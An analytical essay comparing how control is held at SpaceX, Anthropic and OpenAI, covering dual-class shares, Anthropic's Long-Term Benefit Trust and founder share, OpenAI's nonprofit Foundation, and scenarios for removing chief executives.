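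The first five Class B directors were Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, Gracias, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek. All shareholders together elect the other three, initially Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Musk can choose both groups while he has more than half of all votes. If he loses that majority, he can still choose the five Class B directors as long as he holds most of the Class B shares.

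Class B holders are also the only people who can remove Musk from the board or as chairman and chief executive. He has more than 90% of those shares, so the smallest controlling group for this decision is Musk alone. Even if the seven other directors and every Class A shareholder agreed, they could not dismiss him without his Class B votes.

Musk can remove any of the other Class B directors by signing a written consent, with no need for cause, a meeting or notice. He can remove the remaining three directors in the same way, because he has a majority of all votes. He is only one of eight directors, but if he expected to lose a board vote, he could replace his opponents beforehand, provided he found people willing to take their seats.

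SpaceX's board considers five of its eight directors independent. As a controlled company, SpaceX is exempt from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that handles pay and nominations, and it uses that exemption. Gracias, Ehrenpreis and Nosek sit on the committee. Ehrenpreis is also a director of Tesla, Musk's electric car company.

### Musk's votes and shares after the listing

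The May version of the prospectus put Musk's stake at 12.3% of the Class A shares, 93.6% of Class B and 85.1% of the votes, investingLive (2026) reported. Those figures describe the company before it sold new shares, and they include 350 million Class B shares that Musk only had options to buy.

SpaceX sold 638,888,888 Class A shares in the offering, including all the extra shares the banks had the right to buy. For a sale of that size, the company put Musk's voting power at 82.3%, excluding the options, based on share counts from March 31. The May 1 counts in the same document would put him at 83.4%, mainly because other holders had converted some of their Class B shares in the meantime.

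Figures for Musk's share of the equity differ. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, the same figures that investors cited in their letter before the listing. Based on the full share count, he holds 46% of the equity.

The difference seems to come from 1.3 billion Class B shares that SpaceX issued to Musk as performance pay. He can vote all of these shares now, but he keeps them only if he meets certain targets. One billion depend on SpaceX reaching a series of market values and establishing a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on market value and on data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Excluding all 1.3 billion shares and using the share counts from before the listing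 reproduces both press figures.

| Shares counted (March 31 figures) | Musk's share of the company | Musk's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing, without unearned shares | 42% | 79% |
| After the listing, without unearned shares | 40% | 78% |
| After the listing, all issued shares | 46% | 82% |

Later share issues will hardly change Musk's voting power. SpaceX agreed to pay EchoStar partly with 262 million Class A shares. At the listing price, it would have needed about 444 million more to buy the coding company Cursor, which it has since acquired. Together, these shares would reduce his voting power by less than one percentage point. Under the charter, SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

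### How much he could sell

As at Meta, Class B shares convert to Class A when sold, so each one that Musk sells to an outsider costs him ten votes and lowers the total by nine. After the listing he had about 53.0 billion votes out of 64.4 billion. If he sells x billion Class B shares, he is left with exactly half of the votes when:

53.0 − 10x = (64.4 − 9x) / 2

Solving this gives x of about 3.8. Musk could sell roughly 3.8 billion of his 5.2 billion Class B shares, or 73% (74% using the May 1 counts), before losing his majority. Those shares would be worth about $510 billion at the expected listing price of $135.

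Not counting the unearned shares, Musk holds only about 3.9 billion Class B shares outright, so he could sell nearly all of those 3.9 billion and still have half of the votes.

Musk would need even fewer shares to keep control of the board. He can elect the five Class B directors as long as he owns more Class B shares than all other holders combined. They own about 477 million, which is about 3.6% of the company. The limits that Meta's special committee negotiated stop Zuckerberg at about 7.8%.

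Musk's unearned shares alone put him well above the threshold. If he sold every share he holds outright, he would still have about 45% of all votes, and could elect most of the directors and block his own removal. He gets to keep the unearned shares only if a million people live on Mars. The award also requires him to stay employed at SpaceX, but he controls the vote on whether he stays.

### Limits on proposals and lawsuits

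Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet can put a proposal for equal votes on the ballot and show how many of them support it. SpaceX's bylaws make that very difficult. To submit any proposal other than a director nomination, shareholders must have held at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds less than 18% combined, so no proposal can qualify unless its sponsors ask Musk to vote for it.

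The bylaws set the same 3% minimum for derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually because they think its directors or officers have harmed it. Investors can pool their holdings to reach 3%. Before the listing, Musk and Gracias's funds were the only holders SpaceX named as having more than 5% of either class, so a suit would probably need several large institutions to join.

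Shareholders who sue must use a specialized Texas business court. If another court refuses to send a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration in Houston. Shareholders also give up their right to a jury and cannot bring a class action, which lets many small investors share the cost of a case. SpaceX warns in its filing that courts might not enforce all of these rules, and some of them rest on Texas laws that date only from 2025. If courts uphold the rules, few people will be able to enforce Musk's fiduciary duties.

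The charter also narrows Musk's duties to the company. He may own businesses that compete with SpaceX, and he may take many business opportunities to them without offering SpaceX the chance first. These terms would not stop him from starting another AI company.

### Who approved the purchase of xAI

Musk stood on both sides when SpaceX bought xAI. It is unclear who approved the deal for each company, or whether directors with no stake in xAI negotiated the price. Robert Little, a Gibson Dunn lawyer who helped lead the deal for SpaceX, said his team had to "tackle related party transaction issues" (Gibson Dunn (2026)), but did not say how it did so.

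SpaceX's accounts describe the purchase as a transaction between "entities under common control," meaning that the same person or group controls both companies. Regardless of who formally approved it, any directors who objected would have been opposing someone with the votes to replace them.

Two public companies under Musk's control would ordinarily have handled a deal like the one between SpaceX and xAI through a special committee of independent directors and outside advisers, according to The D&O Diary (2026), which cites the columnist Matt Levine. They would also have obtained an opinion on whether the price was fair, held a shareholder vote and disclosed how the board reached its decision, and they would probably have been sued. The xAI deal took effect on the day Musk announced it, so outsiders had no time to contest it beforehand.

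The price determined how the two companies' shareholders would divide the combined company. At $250 billion, xAI's shareholders received a fifth. If that was too generous, SpaceX's shareholders other than Musk paid for it. Musk owned large stakes in both companies, so a high price cost him as a SpaceX shareholder and benefited him as an xAI shareholder. Valor had also invested in both, so Gracias had interests on each side too.

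Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016 is the obvious precedent. Musk was chairman of both companies and the largest shareholder in each. Tesla shareholders sued, and a Delaware court faulted Tesla for letting Musk influence the negotiations. But it found that the price was fair, and the state's supreme court agreed in 2023 (JD Supra). The price of xAI may also have been fair. If so, the other shareholders did not lose money on the deal, but the decision was still Musk's.

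The purchase is the best evidence that Musk can carry out a merger more or less at will. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if people resisted, because many of SpaceX's investors may have wanted a share in an AI company.

### Chips that Tesla was waiting for

Musk has also moved computing power between companies, including Tesla, where he did not hold a majority. In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal emails from Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips. According to a memo from December 2023, Musk had redirected 12,000 H100 processors from Tesla to X. In exchange, Tesla would receive chips that X had ordered for later delivery. CNBC estimated that the change delayed Tesla's receipt of more than $500 million worth of processors by months. Nvidia staff also wrote that Musk was giving priority to xAI.

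Musk replied that Tesla had "no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on," and that they would have sat in a warehouse. An extension of its Texas factory that would house 50,000 of them was unfinished. This reasonably explains swapping places in the queue. But Musk was weighing Tesla's needs against those of two companies in which he had a much larger stake, and Tesla's shareholders learned of the swap six months later from another company's emails. Some of them sued that month, accusing him of diverting staff and resources to xAI.

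Tesla has one vote per share, and Musk then owned about 13% of the shares, not counting options. He could give the order because he was chief executive of Tesla and also ran the companies that received the chips. There is no sign that Nvidia asked for proof that Tesla's board agreed, and a supplier would not normally ask.

Musk also had leverage at Tesla beyond his job title. In January 2024 he wrote that he would be uncomfortable building Tesla into a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and would otherwise prefer to develop products elsewhere. Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel argue in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) that directors and investors may defer to a chief executive they believe is irreplaceable, even one with too few votes to control the company. Such power can disappear if investors change their minds, while the voting power of Musk's Class B shares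 at SpaceX does not depend on anyone's opinion of him.

Today X and xAI are both part of SpaceX, so moving chips between them is an internal matter. SpaceX's growing dealings with Tesla still involve a conflict of interest. SpaceX and Tesla are working together on Macrohard, a project to create a software company run entirely by AI, and on a chip-making venture called Terafab. As of June they had not settled the financial terms or who would own the resulting technology. SpaceX's audit committee is supposed to review most such transactions. It began with two members, Glein and Jurvetson, and Musk can remove either of them from the board.

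### One accountable founder

SpaceX is a stronger case for founder control than Meta's metaverse project. Its first three rocket launches failed, and it later spent years learning to land and reuse boosters. Starlink's operating profit rose from $0.5 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2025. Goshen and Hamdani have plans like this in mind when they argue that investors might dismiss a founder too early. Musk made a similar point in a 2013 email to staff. He was reluctant to list SpaceX before it had a system for reaching Mars because he thought public shareholders would be a poor fit for such a long project.

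Defenders can also argue that with one founder in charge, everyone knows who is responsible. Musk cannot blame a committee for a failed project, and his wealth falls with the share price. But nobody else can dismiss him, so it is odd to call him accountable. The share price gives him a reason to be careful only while he owns a lot of stock, and SpaceX warns investors that he has no obligation to keep any after the initial restrictions on selling expire.

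In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that a founder who sells shares keeps the full private benefit of control. This problem could become severe at SpaceX, where 3.6% of the company could be enough to choose most of the board. Musk now holds nearly half of the shares, far more than that minimum.

In a letter of June 9, before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026) criticized both the unequal votes and the separate right of Class B holders to elect 51% of the board. It pointed out that the right to elect these directors lasts as long as a single Class B share remains. Replacing the ten-vote shares with one-vote shares would therefore not give other investors control of the board unless SpaceX also changed how it elects directors. Any change to the rights of Class B shares requires the Class B holders' consent.

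These rights have no expiry date. When Musk asked for initial control of OpenAI in 2017, he told his co-founders that this would change quickly. SpaceX's charter lets him pass Class B shares to family members and certain trusts, which would keep their ten votes each. His heirs could therefore choose most of the board of a frontier AI company, even if they know nothing about rockets or AI.

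## Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share

No one person can elect or remove most of Anthropic's directors, whereas Musk can at SpaceX and Zuckerberg can at Meta. A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and seven founders elect the other three through the Founder LLC, a company they own together. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

The founders can win any ordinary shareholder vote, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. The trustees choose most of the board, which could dismiss him. If the founders and trustees seriously disagreed, the outcome would depend largely on who can rewrite or end the trust.

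### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors could already put the public interest ahead of some profit. Without the trust, however, ordinary shareholders would have elected those directors and could have replaced any who gave up too much profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to align the company's governance with its mission. The trustees, who gain nothing from a higher share price, would choose some of the directors and eventually most of them.

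The trust owns Class T stock, which pays no dividends and has no vote on ordinary shareholder matters but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic originally issued 1,000 of these shares and merged them into one in September 2026 without changing their power.

The lawyers who drafted the arrangement described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust's power was to grow in stages until it could elect a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an early version of the charter set the last stage to begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

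Anthropic must also tell the trust about some major actions in advance. Before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and the transfer of most of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter then in force. Notice does not let the trustees block an action, but it gives them time to talk to the directors they elected, or to replace them. A *Wall Street Journal* article, translated in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which it can probably do mainly through its directors.

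The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They cannot order engineers to stop a training run or stop Amodei from moving computers to a new project. If they object to what management is doing, they can give advice and, if it is ignored, change the board.

### The trustees

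Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, were on the board at the time. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and a majority of them can appoint a new trustee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus.

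Four people were trustees at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced on July 9.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and who joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

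The fifth seat was vacant. Shah is the only original trustee who remains. Zachary Robinson, another of the first five, left around the time Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Cuéllar is not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. With four trustees in office, a majority requires three, so any two can prevent a majority.

The founders no longer choose trustees, but they hear about appointments beforehand. The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. According to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt from the usual rule on independent committees because the trust's power over the board makes it a controlled company. This exemption allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee.

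### Seven board seats and a long vacancy

In early October 2026, six people sat on the board. The listing changed who elects some of the seats.

| Director in early October | Elected by | Who elects the seat since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally |
| Daniela Amodei, president and board chair | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally |
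| Yasmin Razavi, an investor | Preferred shareholders | Shareholders generally |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, a former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | – | The trust |

The founders' special share decides the general vote, so in practice the founders fill the first three board seats. It is not clear whether Razavi kept her seat. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed the Amodeis and one director still to be named, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

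Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026, gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board for the first time, but the majority lasted only weeks. In May one of those appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned, apparently because of a conflict of interest, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by appointing someone, but the seat was still empty on October 7.

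Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke tied board votes if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. During the vacancy, the two Amodeis and Razavi could therefore have outvoted all three of the trust's directors on an ordinary question, such as how much to spend on a new model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could not have broken a tie over his own removal because he would have had a conflict of interest.

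It is uncertain whether the tie-break still applies after the listing. Such a rule has no effect when all seven directors are present and voting, but if one trust seat were empty, it would move control of most decisions from the trust's side of the board to the founders' side. Filling empty seats quickly is therefore one of the most useful things the trustees can do.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offering price of $83 a share. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

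| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, for 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | The Founder LLC | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

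Class N shares give Anthropic's largest outside investors no vote on general matters. After the listing, Amazon had 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before counting the extra shares that the banks could buy. If their shares had votes and the founders had no special share, the two would be obvious allies for anyone trying to replace directors. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gains votes that the partner never had.

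Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through others. Zinner points out that contracts give suppliers some of the influence that their shares do not. The contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. The company has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. A supplier that threatened to withhold chips might get more attention than a shareholder with a 14% vote, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used its contract this way.

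Class E shares are unusual because they give employees votes but no additional share of the company's profits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. The shares carry votes on specified protections in the company's structure, but not on the choice of directors. These votes may determine whether the founders can overrule the trust.

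### Why new shares cannot dilute the founders

Anthropic's Class F share has a fixed percentage of the vote, and its number of votes changes to maintain that percentage. Zuckerberg's shares in Meta each have a fixed number of votes, so his voting power falls a little whenever Meta issues new voting shares.

Suppose Class A shareholders have A votes between them and the Class F share has F votes. The charter sets F so that:

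F / (F + A) = 0.501

Solving for F gives:

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

The founders' share therefore always has slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined. If there are 12 billion Class A shares, it has about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic then sells another billion, the founders' share gains about 1.004 billion votes, so the founders still have 50.1% of the total. The November sale raised about $117 billion for Anthropic after costs without reducing the founders' majority.

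The founders did not have this power while Anthropic was private. In September 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve the new share, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Investors who had bought voting stock could therefore vote on the change before they lost most of their influence, and those who bought in November already knew the terms.

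Anthropic's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Its prospectus also gives examples of the company forgoing revenue. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image or video generators so that it could devote computing power to its research and safety priorities. These are fair examples of restraint, though a company short of chips might also make the second choice for commercial reasons. Anthropic made both choices under the founders' leadership when investors had more votes than they have now, so the examples don't show that the founders needed a permanent majority.

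### Four founders out of seven

Besides the two Amodeis, the Founder LLC's members are Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority directs all of it. If four members support a candidate for director and three do not, that candidate gets the share's full 50.1% of the vote. The other three would lose even if they voted their own Class A shares with every outside investor, because all the other shares together carry only 49.9%.

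Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC and so has no vote in it. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A shareholders in effect decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of Class F votes also go to it, and it passes with 60% overall.

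Seven people voting yes or no cannot tie, so a tie could happen only if someone abstained, a member had left, or there were more than two options. The founders' own Class A shares would then matter more than usual. So would the shares of two charities, which Dario Amodei can vote under two agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, or if removed for cause. The number needed to direct the Class F share falls as members leave:

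- With six or seven members, four must agree.
- With four or five, three must agree.
- With three, two are enough.

Two people could therefore end up controlling the founders' majority. If the Amodeis and one other founder were the last three in the LLC, the brother and sister could direct 50.1% of the general vote. They could choose three directors and approve or defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal, but they could not elect a majority of the board.

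The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters described the test as applying to co-founders "or their successors." If the founders can name successors, the share could outlast all of them. It lacks the kind of sunset clause that Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend, because there is no set date on which other shareholders decide whether it should continue.

After the share ends, Class A shareholders will elect the directors in the three general seats. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so these shareholders will not be able to replace all three directors in one year. Even if they choose all three, those directors will be a minority of the board while the trust exists. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove a director with a staggered term only for cause, so the trust's power to replace its own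 directors at will would depend on the charter.

### A majority of the votes with 2% of the company

The founders own ordinary Class A stock as well as the Class F share. Lichtenberg reports that each had about 240 million shares before the listing, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes. The 5% figure implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so each founder owned roughly 1.4% and the seven together owned about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives Dario Amodei a higher stake, about 2%.

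The seven founders sold 23.65 million shares between them in the offering, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Each kept stock worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

The table shows the estimated effect of the pledge on their stake, assuming about 18.3 billion shares after the listing, about 12 billion of them Class A.

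| | Founders' share of the company | Value per founder at $83 a share | Founders' share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the listing | 9% | $20 billion | 57% |
| After giving away 80% | 1.8% | $4 billion | 51–52% |
| After giving away 98% | 0.2% | $0.4 billion | 50.2% |

The last row is there because, according to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. Four founders who had each given away that much would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic, far below the 7.8% Zuckerberg must keep at Meta or the 3.6% Musk needs at SpaceX.

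After the pledge, the founders will have almost thirty times as many votes as their equity would ordinarily give them, compared with four and a half times for Zuckerberg. That gap is very large by the measure used in research on dual-class companies, and Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict trouble.

The prediction may not carry over directly, for two reasons. The founders in those studies could usually elect the whole board, while Anthropic's founders elect a minority. Anthropic's founders are also giving the money away, so they gain less from higher profits and lose less from lower ones. Anthropic wants its leaders to be able to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, which is easier for someone with less stock. However, a smaller stake doesn't discourage a founder who wants power or influence rather than money.

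The pledge may shift less voting power than wealth. If the charities that receive the shares sign agreements like the two already in force, Amodei would vote their stock as well. That would make little difference while the founders agree, but it could help him if they split.

### Who can change or end the trust

People who wanted to weaken the trust could try to change what its Class T share does, which requires amending Anthropic's charter. Or they could change the rules of the trust itself, for example by replacing the trustees or ending the trust.

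Before the listing, the trustees had strong protection against losing their power through the charter. Turning the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

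Anthropic and its lawyers had acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. They presented this power as a failsafe for an experimental structure, in case the trustees used their own power badly and nobody else could stop them. Reports from before the listing put the final threshold at 85% of the votes. In June, a Fortune (2026) article about a Harvard law paper called the stockholders' power a "kill switch," though the paper still judged Anthropic's governance model to be better than OpenAI's.

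The power now seems to belong mainly to insiders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the purpose of Class E, which gives employees a vote on changes to certain protections. It also implies that the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, even with 50.1% of the general vote.

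Outside shareholders are in a weaker position than before. They hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win a majority, let alone 85%, if the founders oppose a change. The trust is now better protected from investors who want higher profits, the danger Anthropic emphasized in 2023, but less protected from the people who run the company.

How secure the trust is depends on what proportion of employees must agree, which Mowshowitz's conclusion does not specify. A simple majority might be easy to get in a week of crisis, when staff are angry about a decision. A requirement of 85% would let a fairly small group of doubters protect the trust. Until that number is clear, all that can be said is that the founders need enough employees to agree and do not need the trustees.

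Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." According to the Reuters article that KSL published, a new holder who was not bound by the company's mission would still face a board with legal duties toward its public benefit purpose. Those duties would limit the directors, but the holder choosing most of them might have no interest in the mission.

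### A dispute over the chief executive

Suppose that after a serious safety failure, three of the four trustees conclude that Dario Amodei should go, but all seven founders disagree. The board has seven members.

The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, so they ask the four directors they elected to do it. All four would have to vote for dismissal, because the founders chose the other three and two of those are the Amodeis. If Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and the fourth director agree, the motion passes four to three. The founders' 50.1% does not help them here, because shareholders do not vote on the motion. At SpaceX, by contrast, only Class B holders can remove Musk under the charter.

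If one of the four directors refuses, the trustees can remove her and elect someone who agrees with them. But Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If she holds that seat and the founders, or directors they elected, must give the approval, they could hold up her replacement. The trustees would then control only three seats on their own, one short of a majority, and would need cooperation to fill the fourth.

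An empty trust seat would make dismissal harder too. With three directors on each side, the motion would fail if everybody voted. If Amodei left the room because of his conflict of interest, the motion could pass three to two. If he stayed and abstained, three votes with six directors present would not be enough under Delaware's default rule.

Even if the dismissal went through, Amodei would still be a director, and the founders could keep re-electing him. He might also remain in the Founder LLC, because the grounds Reuters listed for losing membership include quitting and removal for cause, but not dismissal without cause. The board's stated reason for dismissing him could therefore determine whether the founders had seven votes in the LLC or six.

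The founders' best response would be to appeal to the staff. If enough employees voted with them, they could overrule the trust, give other people the power to choose the four directors, and have the new board bring Amodei back. Meanwhile, a new chief executive could give orders, change the passwords and try to persuade the same employees. The trustees could move faster than the founders, because four directors can act in an afternoon and an employee vote takes longer to organize.

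So the trustees could probably dismiss Amodei, but they could not keep him out if the founders and enough of the employees wanted him back. The founders' support would not be enough if he had lost the confidence of the staff.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, a majority of the company's employees, who had no formal vote, threatened to resign. Anthropic's employees have a vote and forfeit it if they leave for a competitor, which gives them a reason to stay and vote instead of resigning. But they work for the chief executive whose job is at stake, so they may not feel entirely free to vote against him.

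Conversely, the founders would struggle to dismiss Amodei if the trustees supported him. Even if six founders turned against him, the directors they can elect hold only three votes. The founders would need to win over at least one trust-elected director or persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust.

The trust's directors can block a merger on the board if they vote together, and four founders can block it in the shareholder vote. If both groups support the merger, outside shareholders cannot prevent it, even if they all vote no.

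### Which criticisms the prospectus answered

The most common complaint about the trust was its secrecy. For three years Anthropic cited the trust as evidence that it would act responsibly but kept the trust agreement private. The *Wall Street Journal* still called the trust opaque on October 22, 2026. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus. The filing largely answers the complaint, but it came late, after securities law had given the company a strong reason to publish.

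In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He added that the trust could be powerless without anyone sabotaging it. The trustees have the difficult job of resisting people with huge incentives, and a badly drafted agreement could leave them too weak to do it.

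The prospectus shows that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and that outside investors can no longer end it without the founders. But it also confirms Stein-Perlman's point that other people could overrule the trustees, although who can do so has changed.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Anthropic's governance as weak and open to influence from investors. The listing greatly weakened investors' formal influence, since they lost their own board seat and the largest partners cannot vote. But Anthropic still depends just as much on their money and chips.

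The slow appointments are harder to excuse. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that the trust's appointees did not become a majority until April 2026. That was ahead of the September 2027 deadline Anthropic had promised. But the company had raised more than $6 billion by late 2024, and under the older charter the trust may have been entitled to a majority by about the middle of 2025, some nine months before it had one. Either way, the trustees then left a seat empty for at least four months, shortly before one of the largest stock offerings in history.

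It also can't change who chose the first trustees. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because only one of them is left and the founders have no formal vote on new ones. But each group of trustees picks the next, so the board's original choices may still have some influence on who serves today.

The trustees' expertise has changed more than the rules for choosing them. One of the first five was Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The current four come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be well equipped to notice a dishonest executive or a reckless financial plan. But they would have to rely on experts to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to train, and most of the people who know the model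 best work for Amodei.

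## OpenAI's nonprofit parent

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Eleven people govern the Foundation and choose their own successors. No founder of OpenAI has a special class of shares.

The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it chooses the company's whole board, not just a majority. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them are supervising themselves.

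### How a charity came to control a business

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, according to the certificate that OpenAI (2017) filed with California's registry of charities. Such a corporation has no shareholders who could claim its profits or vote out its directors. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's early tax filings described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return."

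By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computers than donors were likely to give. It created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also managed the subsidiary.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. A new PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. In April 2025, former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers opposed the plan in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, rather than to build it. They argued that the nonprofit's control was so important to that purpose that its directors would breach their duty to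 the public by giving it up.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act on this argument because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. After talks with both offices, OpenAI withdrew the plan on May 5, 2025. OpenAI (2025) said in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder in the new company. Not For Private Gain replied that the revised plan still weakened the mission, because the directors of a PBC do not normally have to put its public purpose first.

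The final deal, the recapitalization of October 28, 2025, partly met that objection. On safety and security issues, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, but otherwise they have only the ordinary duties of directors of a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three structures, and the table gives its main points.

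| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Manages it | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

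### What the Foundation can decide

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds these shares, only its board can appoint directors of the business, and the board can also remove them. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025). Delaware's attorney general set nearly identical conditions.

The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

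- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- merge, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or most other new stock that can vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

Investors therefore cannot take the Class N rights away. The Foundation's board can give them up, and the memorandum sets no special majority for that decision. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the change, but has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop the proposal.

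Class N is separate from the Foundation's investment in the business. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire investment and still choose the board. An incorporation agent's post, *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports 17,870,000,001 authorized common shares. The one share above the round number is probably the Class N share.

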